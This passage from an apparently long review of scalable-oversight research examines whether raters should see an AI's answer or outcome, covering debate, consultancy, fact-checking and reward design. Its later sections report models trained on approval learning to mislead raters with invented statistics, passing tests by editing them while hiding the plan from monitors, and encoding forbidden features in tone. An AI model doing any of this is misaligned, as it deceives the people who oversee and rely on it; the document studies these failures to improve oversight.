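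The additional reward helped in both cases. Zongqi Wang's models did better than ones trained only on verdicts, and the team could get similar gains with fewer human critiques by training another model to predict the bonus. With the multiplied reward, Binghai Wang and colleagues raised the score for reasons from 25% to 37%. Verdicts were also more accurate than with training on verdicts alone, by 3 and 7 percentage points on two standard tests. So rewarding reasons did not make results worse here, as Lightman and colleagues had also found in mathematics.

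Neither formula gives credit for good reasons that lead to the other verdict. Zongqi Wang's team justifies this by reporting that critiques behind wrong verdicts were almost always flawed. But these tasks count a verdict as wrong if it differs from what a person preferred, and a critique as flawed if it differs from what that person wrote. If the person chose a response because they already agreed with it, a model that argues well for the other response fails both tests. The model then learns to reproduce the person's reasons along with the preference. To prevent that, a developer would have to change how people make the original judgements, and blinding could help with this.

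## What oversight experiments show about seeing the AI's answer

Scalable oversight is research into how people can judge AI work that they couldn't reliably check alone. Judges know the AI's answer before they start checking in some experiments but not in others. In nearly all of them, judges decide which answer is right, not whether the reasoning behind it is sound, so the experiments are better evidence about how an AI's answer affects which answer judges choose than about how it would affect their grades for reasoning.

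### Checking an answer after reading it

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who research a question after reading an AI's answer to it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. The researchers gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 hard questions each, spread over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and nobody could find the right one by pasting the question into a search engine. For each question, participants went through three stages:

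1. They read the question and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
2. They read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. In fact it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

A randomly chosen half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. When the task was to translate a sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two Lojban verbs that might mean "cry".

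This guidance didn't help. People who received it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the others, a difference well within chance. After about 16 hours of research each, neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI.

Poor guidance was part of the problem. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

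More worryingly, people became more confident in the AI's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many seem to have treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

A judge can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search finds no problem with it. Suppose a judge thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. If the research finds nothing, the chance rises to 81%. But across all the wrong answers, this judge's average confidence should fall to about 57%, because research exposes 30% of them. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. They probably gave too much weight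 to searches that found nothing, though some may have found sources that were wrong in the same way as the AI. With only 12 wrong answers, a few unusually misleading questions could also have had a large effect.

The research was of some use. By the end, participants had raised the odds they gave the AI's answer by about twice as large a factor when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

### Ten people who never saw the answer

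Both randomised groups saw the AI's answer, so the comparison between them can't show whether hiding it would have helped. The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025) adds a group of ten people who researched the same questions without AI help. They got 73% right on average, about the same as the other participants.

This is the study's only evidence about working without the AI's answer, and it's weak because the group had only ten people and the researchers didn't assign them to it at random. The 95% interval for the average runs from about 64% to 82%, so hiding the answer could have lowered or raised the average by several points. The study shows a risk in letting judges see the AI's answer, but doesn't measure the benefit of hiding it.

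Scores varied more among the ten than among people who saw the AI's answer without guidance, with standard deviations of 12 and 4 percentage points respectively. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone. When people could see the answer, their scores clustered around the AI's own score of 75%.

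One explanation is that seeing the AI's answer helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones. If so, a developer would gain most by hiding it from the best raters. Hiding it could also make a group of raters more useful than their average suggests, because people who defer to the same AI share its mistakes. A trial with ten volunteers is too small to establish either point, but a larger one could test both cheaply.

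### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment gave more reason for optimism. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an Anthropic language model while answering multiple-choice questions. The experiment used sandwiching, a design in which the AI knows more about a task than the participants but less than experts, and the participants have to get reliable answers from it without expert help. One task used specialised exam questions, and the other asked about a long story that participants had only five minutes to look through.

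| Task | People alone | AI alone, best method | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Questions about a story | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

People working with the AI scored higher than the AI alone and higher than they did unaided. Participants said they questioned the AI from several angles and looked for inconsistencies. Some asked it for particular facts before asking about the question as a whole, and one said this helped them "not get primed into believing false answers". Asking in this order in effect hid the AI's answer from them until they had looked at some of the evidence.

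After going back to the transcripts, Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the exam results: people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. Participants sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If careful questioning were the main source of the gain, we might expect participants to do better in longer conversations.

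The pattern doesn't prove this, because people probably talk for longer about harder questions, and would get more of those wrong however well they questioned the AI. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole gain. With four options per question, we would expect a score of 57.2% from people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. The AI also scored 57.2% when asked each question once. People who answered what they knew and copied the AI on the rest would score about 76%, and the actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the AI probably does worse on questions that people find hard.

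This can't explain the results for the story, where participants had little knowledge of their own. Recchia and colleagues found no link between how long a conversation about the story lasted and whether it succeeded. Participants could check the AI's claims against the text, and many asked the AI for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

A judge who defers to the AI on everything they don't know gets good results while the AI is weak, but doesn't oversee the answers that most need it. The judge catches the AI's mistakes only on questions they could have answered alone. In the calculation above, the judge's knowledge adds 18 points when the AI is right 57% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same knowledge would add about 2 points, assuming the same fraction of its mistakes were still on questions that ordinary people can answer. Better models tend to stop making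 those mistakes first. Once they have, the judge approves every remaining error, and the approval no longer helps show whether an answer is right. The judge would also miss deliberately false answers to any question outside their knowledge.

This point may already be close on many tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Simply combining human and AI judgements improved on the AI alone by just 0.4 percentage points. To gain more, a developer has to know which items people get right and the AI gets wrong.

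Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment that made the simple strategy less useful. They gave 192 people questions that few of them could answer alone, and let them chat with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with the AI were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

Some of these participants did catch mistakes. The researchers read 72 conversations in which the AI's initial answer was wrong but the person ended up right. In 20 of them, the AI had switched to arguing for the correct answer. In another 40, the person had got the AI to contradict itself, or had pieced the answer together by asking about it in different ways. Such questioning is much closer to real oversight, but it depends on the AI being inconsistent, so it would fail against a model that defended a wrong answer consistently.

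### What debate experiments hide from the judge

Debate and consultancy are two setups in which a judge knows less than the AI. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. Proponents hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. In consultancy, the judge hears from only one adviser.

| Arrangement | What the judge hears | Whether the judge learns the AI's own answer |
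|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One adviser, with an assigned answer that is right half the time | No |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, who argues for the answer it prefers | Yes |
| Debate | Two advisers, each with an assigned answer | No |

The main study by Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, which is closest to how people normally use AI.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy. Most of the advisers were students from New York University's debating team, who stood in for a future AI that argues well. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the advisers could read. Advisers could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and a typical debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

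Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the team added consultancy partway through the project, so the two weren't tested under identical conditions. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the adviser, debate had no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

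Michael and colleagues withheld the story so that judges would have to rely on the advisers, as a person might have to rely on an AI that knows far more. They chose fictional stories so that nobody could answer from general knowledge, and in 91% of debates the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. They also held back each debater's latest statement until both had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have given them away.

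Hiding the story deliberately weakens the judge, to imitate someone evaluating a question beyond their expertise. This is useful for research, but it doesn't protect against bias, and developers should not copy it. Hiding the AI's preferred answer is meant to strengthen the judge, because it removes a reason to stop thinking without removing any evidence about the question. A developer who wants good ratings would give raters the story and withhold the AI's answer.

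Debate and ordinary consultancy hide the adviser's own opinion almost as a side effect. The researchers assign answers at random, so the judge hears what an adviser was assigned to argue rather than what it believes. Michael and colleagues did this to make the two arrangements comparable and to see what happens when an adviser is dishonest. Random assignment also gives judges no reason to defer, since an adviser is right only half the time. Outside the laboratory, judges usually have good reason to think that the AI is right.

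Two later projects varied these arrangements. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also used consultants who were right half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models as judges and compared ordinary consultancy, which conceals the AI's preference, with open consultancy, which reveals it.

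Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one side defends the answer the AI prefers and the other side opposes it. It had no consistent advantage over open consultancy. Judges did better with open debate when the AI's preferred answer was wrong, but worse when it was right. In their preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues found the same benefit on wrong answers when they showed people arguments for both sides, but no matching loss on right ones. But they hadn't planned this analysis, and overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

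A trade-off like this makes overall accuracy a poor measure of oversight. Suppose an opposing argument raises a judge's accuracy from 20% to 50% when the AI is wrong, and lowers it from 95% to 88% when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, the judge's overall accuracy rises by about 2 points. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, overall accuracy falls by about 5 points, even though the judge still catches far more of the AI's errors. Hiding the AI's answer could produce the same trade-off, so tests of blinding should report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

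Judges can also guess what the AI would say, in which case hiding its answer does little. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals. The model will presumably claim to be honest, and the judge may be inclined to believe it because it is so reliable on other subjects.

### Judges who start with an opinion

The judges in the story experiment began with no view of the right answer, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test debate on people with strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested it on such people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19. Their participants were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judged whether claims were true before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o.

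| Judges' views | Debate: right before and after | Consultancy: right before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were about 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate with debate, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups' gains could also be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the experiment doesn't establish that debate works less well for sceptics.

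The experiment was also a fairly weak test of how prior beliefs affect judgement. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so a sceptical outlook did little to reduce accuracy on these claims. For example, someone who strongly supports masks might resist the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

The consultancy sessions show more clearly how judges weigh an AI's stated position against their own. The researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, so the consultant agreed with some judges and disagreed with others.

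| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 18.9% |

The AI consultant's position affected final accuracy more than the judge's first answer did. Among judges who began with the right answer, final accuracy was about 40 points lower when the consultant argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Among those who began with the wrong answer, the gap was 56 points. The judge's first answer made a difference of 15 points when the consultant was right and 30 when it was wrong. People's beliefs strongly influenced their judgement in the syllogism experiments, but here the AI persuaded about half of the judges to abandon a correct answer.

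Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. The Brier score is the average squared error of probability estimates, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always answering 50%.

These results support showing judges an opposing argument, but they don't test blinding, because no group in the study judged the same evidence without an AI arguing for an answer.

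### A wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

A 2026 experiment with teachers comes closer to the work of a rater, because the participants graded other people's answers. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos ran the study with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, and Dolan (2026) describes it in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Each teacher saw a student's work in their own subject, a checklist of which parts were correct, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggested score was always wrong, since by the checklist some of the work deserved 8 and some deserved 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that the score came from an AI, and the rest that it came from a human colleague.

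When the suggested score was too low, the teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct grade if the score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human colleague. The label made no reliable difference when the suggested score was too high.

Teachers who were told that the harsh score came from an AI tended to take its strictness as a sign of competence. But in the survey, teachers rated the AI as less fair, less able and less accountable than a colleague, and most didn't want to use AI for grading. Their general distrust of AI did not make them check its work more carefully. The effect was strongest among younger, better-educated teachers who were confident with technology, so a developer can't expect to avoid it by hiring raters who know AI well.

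All the teachers compared in the experiment had seen a wrong grade, and only the name attached to it differed. The experiment therefore measures how much an AI label adds to a visible grade's influence, not how much influence the grade has by itself. Removing the label would at best reduce teachers' errors to the level seen with a colleague's grade. A developer who shows raters an AI's provisional score should hide the score itself until the raters have recorded their own.

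### Evidence with and without the AI's verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the closest thing to a direct test of blinding. The researchers asked people to check facts in sentences that Google's Gemini models had written. They built an AI assistant that searched the web, picked out quotations, explained how it interpreted them, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. One group of raters saw none of this output, another saw only the search results and quotations, and others also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

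The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI judged 60.5% of them correctly, while a majority vote of unaided people judged 71.3% correctly. The AI did better than people on the full set of 1,918 sentences, so a developer would most want human judgement on these 280.

Showing people only the AI's search results and quotations, without its verdict, worked best. When the hidden verdict was right, these people were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

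When the AI was right, adding its reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 84–86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than with no help. These gains and losses roughly cancelled, so on average the full output did not reliably improve on no help. A bare verdict did less harm than a verdict with reasons or a confidence level. Raters seem to have deferred most when the AI gave an answer and supported it, as a reasoning trace with a visible conclusion does.

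The experiment compares people who saw an AI's evidence with people who also saw its verdict, as a test of blinding should. But it differs from such a test in several ways. The raters judged whether a sentence was true, not whether the AI had reasoned well about it. The group that saw the verdict also saw the AI's reasoning, so the difference between the groups can't be attributed to the verdict alone. The AI had also chosen the quotations used as evidence, which may have hinted at its verdict. Jain and colleagues don't report asking raters to guess the verdict, so we don't know how well it was hidden.

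They also tried sending only the doubtful sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest. With help from the quotations, this method reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when people worked without help. Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the later round.

Practice changed the results in a further experiment. Individual raters' accuracy without any help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the doubtful sentences, the quotations no longer made a reliable difference. Seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence level, now lowered the overall odds of a correct rating by about 27% compared with no help. Hiding the AI's verdict therefore became more important once raters had experience.

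## What is lost when the result is hidden

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, raters lost little when they couldn't see the AI's verdict, because they still had the evidence behind it. They can lose more when the hidden information is a real result, such as whether an answer matched the key, a purchase disappointed the buyer or a forecast came true, because they may learn something from it that the reasoning trace leaves out.

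### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey divided the information about a decision into three classes. Only the decision maker has "actor information", only the person judging the decision has "judge information", and both have "joint information". A result is judge information, which the decision maker couldn't have used, so it has no direct bearing on how well they decided. But it can be a clue to actor information. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle had an accident can reasonably suspect bad decisions.

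The readers of the bypass case knew everything the physician knew, so the result could not reveal any information that only the physician had. Raters of AI work are rarely in that position. A model may have read a document that the rater hasn't seen, or used a fact that it left out of its trace. Baron and Hershey note that results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Training on raters' approval can create a similar problem without any intention to deceive, because a model gets more reward if its trace leaves out whatever would worry the rater.

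Seeing results also helps raters judge similar cases later. A rater who learns that a certain shortcut in the reasoning usually leads to a bad outcome can grade the next trace containing it more accurately. Hiding results permanently would prevent raters from learning this.

Baron and Hershey warn that people may give a result too much weight even when it is relevant. Psychologists have argued about how to tell when this has happened. In one paper, Hershey and Baron criticised other research for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias.

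In the economics paper *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmstrom considered an employer who can't see how hard an employee works and observes only a payoff that depends on both effort and luck. He proved that any additional information about the employee's action, however imperfect, can be worth using in the contract and can make both sides better off. Steven Shavell independently published the same result that year, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, which calls it the informativeness principle. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends it to cases where one of Holmstrom's technical assumptions may fail. The principle implies that an ideal grader would have no reason to ignore an informative result. But it assumes that the employer weights each piece of information correctly, which raters often fail to do.

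### How much weight is too much

A simple calculation, which is illustrative and not taken from published work, shows when hiding the result is better than letting raters misuse it. Suppose a rater who reads a trace forms an estimate of its true quality that is right on average, with an error variance (average squared error) of A. The result provides another estimate, with an error variance of B, which is large when good reasoning often ends badly or bad reasoning often ends well. Suppose also that the two errors are independent.

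If the rater gives the result a weight of w and their own reading a weight of 1 − w, the expected squared error of the grade is

(1 − w)²A + w²B.

This is smallest when w = A/(A + B). Hiding the result sets w to zero, which leaves an error of A. Showing it changes the error by

w × [w(A + B) − 2A],

which is positive only if w is greater than 2A/(A + B). So hiding the result helps only if raters give it more than twice the weight it deserves.

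| Weight on the result | Error when A = 1 and B = 4 | Error when A = 4 and B = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hidden) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.72 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 2.08 |
| 0.8 | 2.60 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With A at 1 and B at 4, the best weight is 0.2 and the limit is 0.4. A rater who gives the result a weight of 0.3 is overusing it but still grades better than a blinded rater. With both at 4, the limit is 1, so hiding the result never helps, even if the rater ignores the trace and copies the result. The same is true whenever A is at least as large as B. In the bypass case, the result of the operation gave no information about the physician's reasoning, so the best weight was zero and any weight above that made the grade worse.

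Hiding results is most useful when raters understand the work well and results depend heavily on luck, as when an experienced doctor grades a difficult diagnosis. It is least useful when the work is beyond the rater and the result is reliable, as with a hard mathematics problem whose answer is a large number. As tasks outgrow the rater, the rater's judgment of the reasoning becomes less reliable, so even a less reliable result can be worth showing. This makes blinding less promising as a way for people to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. However, results often become less reliable on such tasks too. The results of a long-term plan may take years to arrive and be hard to interpret, in which case neither the rater nor the result is a good guide.

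Averaging several raters' grades strengthens the case for hiding the result. Averaging reduces the error from their independent misreadings, but not the error in the result, because they all see the same one. If A and B are both 4 and five raters grade each trace, the error of their average reading falls to 0.8. Hiding the result then helps once the result's weight exceeds one-third, whereas with a single rater it never did. The benefit is smaller if the raters tend to misread the same traces in the same way.

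The errors in the reading and the result may also be correlated. A hurried rater may take the struck-out sixes in 16/64 for shorthand, and the right answer also makes the solution look better than it is. If C is the covariance of the two errors, the best weight becomes (A − C)/(A + B − 2C), and the limit is still twice the best weight. With A at 1 and B at 4, a correlation of 0.25 lowers the limit from 0.4 to 0.25. At a correlation of 0.5, any weight on the result makes the grade worse. A negative correlation raises the limit, because the errors tend to cancel. Correlation doesn't change the conclusion for hard tasks, because the limit is still 1 or more if A is at least as large as B.

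A developer could estimate these quantities. If experts carefully grade a sample of traces, comparing the experts' grades with those of blinded raters gives A, and comparing the experts' grades with the results gives B. Randomly telling raters that an answer was right or wrong shows how much weight they give to results.

### AI judges with and without a reference answer

The clearest evidence for showing the answer comes from AI judges. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full solutions. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test and collected 1,200 answers from six AI models. Experts marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers checked how often AI judges agreed with the experts.

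The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o judged with no reference answer, with one it wrote itself, or with one from an expert.

| Task | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers, when GPT-4o could solve the problem | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choosing between two answers, when it could not | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
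| Grading one answer, when it could solve the problem | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grading one answer, when it could not | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

An expert's answer helped most on the problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve, as the calculation would predict for a weak reader with a reliable answer key. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, judged better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did without one. When GPT-4o used its own wrong answer as the reference, it judged no better than with no reference, and it seems to have done worse when choosing between two answers.

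The benefit depends on the reference being right. Krumdick and colleagues also edited the experts' solutions to look similar but reach wrong answers. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement between five AI judges and the experts was 0.69 with a correct reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. The wrong references mostly led judges to reject correct answers, though occasionally a judge identified the mistake and overruled the reference.

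Wrong reference answers are a practical problem. Of the 40 questions from the existing test, 15 had a GPT-4-written reference answer that was either incorrect or reached the right result through invalid reasoning. The researchers had to correct these before using them.

The study provides limited evidence about grading reasoning, for two reasons. The human experts could see the same reference solutions as the AI judges, so some of their agreement may come from deferring to the same text. The judges also had to decide whether an answer was correct, which is easier with a correct reference. Sun and colleagues found that a right answer can make AI graders accept faulty steps, so the same reference could make a judge's marks more accurate for answers but less accurate for reasoning.

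### Feedback after the consequences

Liang and colleagues found a larger benefit from showing results when the person giving feedback lacked information that the AI had. They trained shopping assistants on simulated customers' ratings, given either immediately or after the purchase, and then tested the assistants on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and asked the assistant about products whose features they couldn't see. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

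| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product, with lower positive scores for suitable products that cost more. Before people knew the result, they rated the two assistants almost equally, so a developer couldn't have used those ratings to tell which one served them better.

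Liang and colleagues explain this in terms of prediction. A customer who rates advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess by exaggerating. If the customer rates the advice after seeing the result, exaggerating no longer raises the rating. The result can even come from the AI's own simulation, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't increase its reward by distorting it.

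Buying a television is a good case for showing raters the result, but an easy one. A television either has an 8K screen or doesn't, so luck plays almost no part and a bad purchase is strong evidence of bad advice. Advice about an investment or an operation is different, because a sound recommendation can end badly. If people rated that advice after learning the result, they might penalise honest advisers for bad luck. A developer could reduce this problem by simulating many possible results for each piece of advice and showing raters the whole range.

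### Forecasters accountable for process or outcomes

The incentives of the person doing the reasoning also matter. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer only for the result. Much of the earlier research favoured process accountability, because people who worry about results may think less carefully or stick with failing plans.

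Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, questioned whether this holds over longer periods. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. The forecasters estimated the chances of geopolitical events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their estimates as the news changed. They found that outcome accountability had long-term benefits in this uncertain and changing environment.

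Guidelines for good reasoning may protect beginners from common mistakes but later discourage them from trying anything else. People judged on whether they follow accepted practice have a good excuse when a forecast fails and little reason to experiment, while people judged on accuracy can drop a method that has stopped working. Holding people accountable for their reasoning may have a different advantage, because they must explain their thinking in words that others can use.

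The study didn't hide results from graders, so it doesn't test blinding. It is more relevant to what a developer chooses to reward. A model trained only on blinded grades for reasoning may learn the habits that raters recognise as careful, with little pressure to find better ones. The forecasters also had many questions to learn from, and would have learned much less from a single result.

Accountability of any kind has limits. The dissertation *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), supervised by Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the tournament study, found that accountability generally did not improve judgements on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse. When results depend mostly on luck, people can learn little from being rewarded for them.

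### How training can make wrong answers convincing

If the reward depends on whether raters approve of the reasoning, a model can increase it by reasoning better or by becoming more persuasive. Results help a developer tell which is happening. Without them, approval may rise during training while the quality of the work stays the same.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often raters made mistakes before and after a model's training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, the model wrote a program. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run their own tests. The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience.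 They saw the model's answer but no answer key, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used rewards from a model of general preferences, learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. The other used rewards from a model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments like these. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

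| Task and source of reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the outputs were barely more often correct. In one case raters did worse than chance. Raters had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

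Training had increased the error in the raters' own reading, which is A in the earlier calculation. So if a developer hides results because raters read well at the start of training, those raters may no longer read well later.

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One answer included made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Training also made the programs harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to recognise as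 wrong.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for true correctness, it improved at the task and its wrong outputs misled raters far less often. This supports the idea that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The size of the effect is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither model saw the full passage during training. The reward model saw none of it, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained saw only the beginning, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough to answer the question. In a rerun of the original setup, the model ended up choosing the same option about 98% of the time.

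Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences. This time they used a newer model, gave both models the full passage and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of falling as reward increased. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy still didn't fall as its reward rose. The original effect therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

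The researchers who repeated part of Wen and colleagues' work covered only one of the three cases and did not rerun the study with human raters, so they haven't shown that people would evaluate the new model's answers accurately. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate and meant to represent raters who can't check everything.

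This training, like the debate experiments that withheld the story, weakened the grader by removing evidence. A developer who withholds results should instead give raters more of the underlying evidence and more time to check it, since the raters can no longer use the result to catch a false claim.

Other experiments had results similar to Wen's. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on evaluators' approval raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression. A rater who sees only the reasoning may have trouble catching the last kind, because each statement is accurate.

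Hiding results also leaves other misleading cues in view. Chinander and Schweitzer (2003), in *The input bias*, found that irrelevant measures of input, such as the time an employee spends in the office, influence how people judge the quality of an outcome. Similarly, a long trace with many checks may look careful even if the checks are trivial. If raters reward visible effort, training will produce more of it.

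Examining a model's internals to detect misleading outputs is not yet a dependable substitute for checking results. Wen and colleagues tried a probe for bad behaviour, which worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code under certain conditions. On the programming model trained with the flawed reward, the probe did little better than guessing.

### Hiding the reasoning from the reward

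Some developers do the opposite and hide the reasoning trace from whatever calculates the reward, so that only the final answer or action affects the reward. They do this to preserve the trace as evidence of what the model is doing.

Many current models write a private reasoning trace before the answer that users see. Suppose a monitor finds a trace in which the model plans to pass a software test by editing the test. If the developer penalises such plans during training, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by no longer editing tests or by editing them without writing down the plan. The loan model in the MONA experiments did something similar when it hid nationality in the tone of its summaries.

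Several leading developers try to avoid directly rewarding or penalising private reasoning traces, and use them mainly for monitoring and investigation. Practice varies, and outsiders often can't check how carefully a company has kept monitoring separate from training.

The two kinds of blinding protect different things:

| | Hide the result from the rater | Hide the reasoning from the reward |
|---|---|---|
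| What the grader sees | The steps | The final answer or action |
| What it is meant to prevent | A good or bad result changing the grade for the steps | Training the model to write steps that please a grader |
| What it can still reward | Convincing but false reasoning | A right answer reached through faulty reasoning |

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning, or trace, is honest or complete. A model may do part of its reasoning without writing it down. Rewarding answers still shapes the trace indirectly, because training reinforces whatever the model wrote on the way to a rewarded answer. Training on the visible answer may affect the trace too, since the same model writes both.

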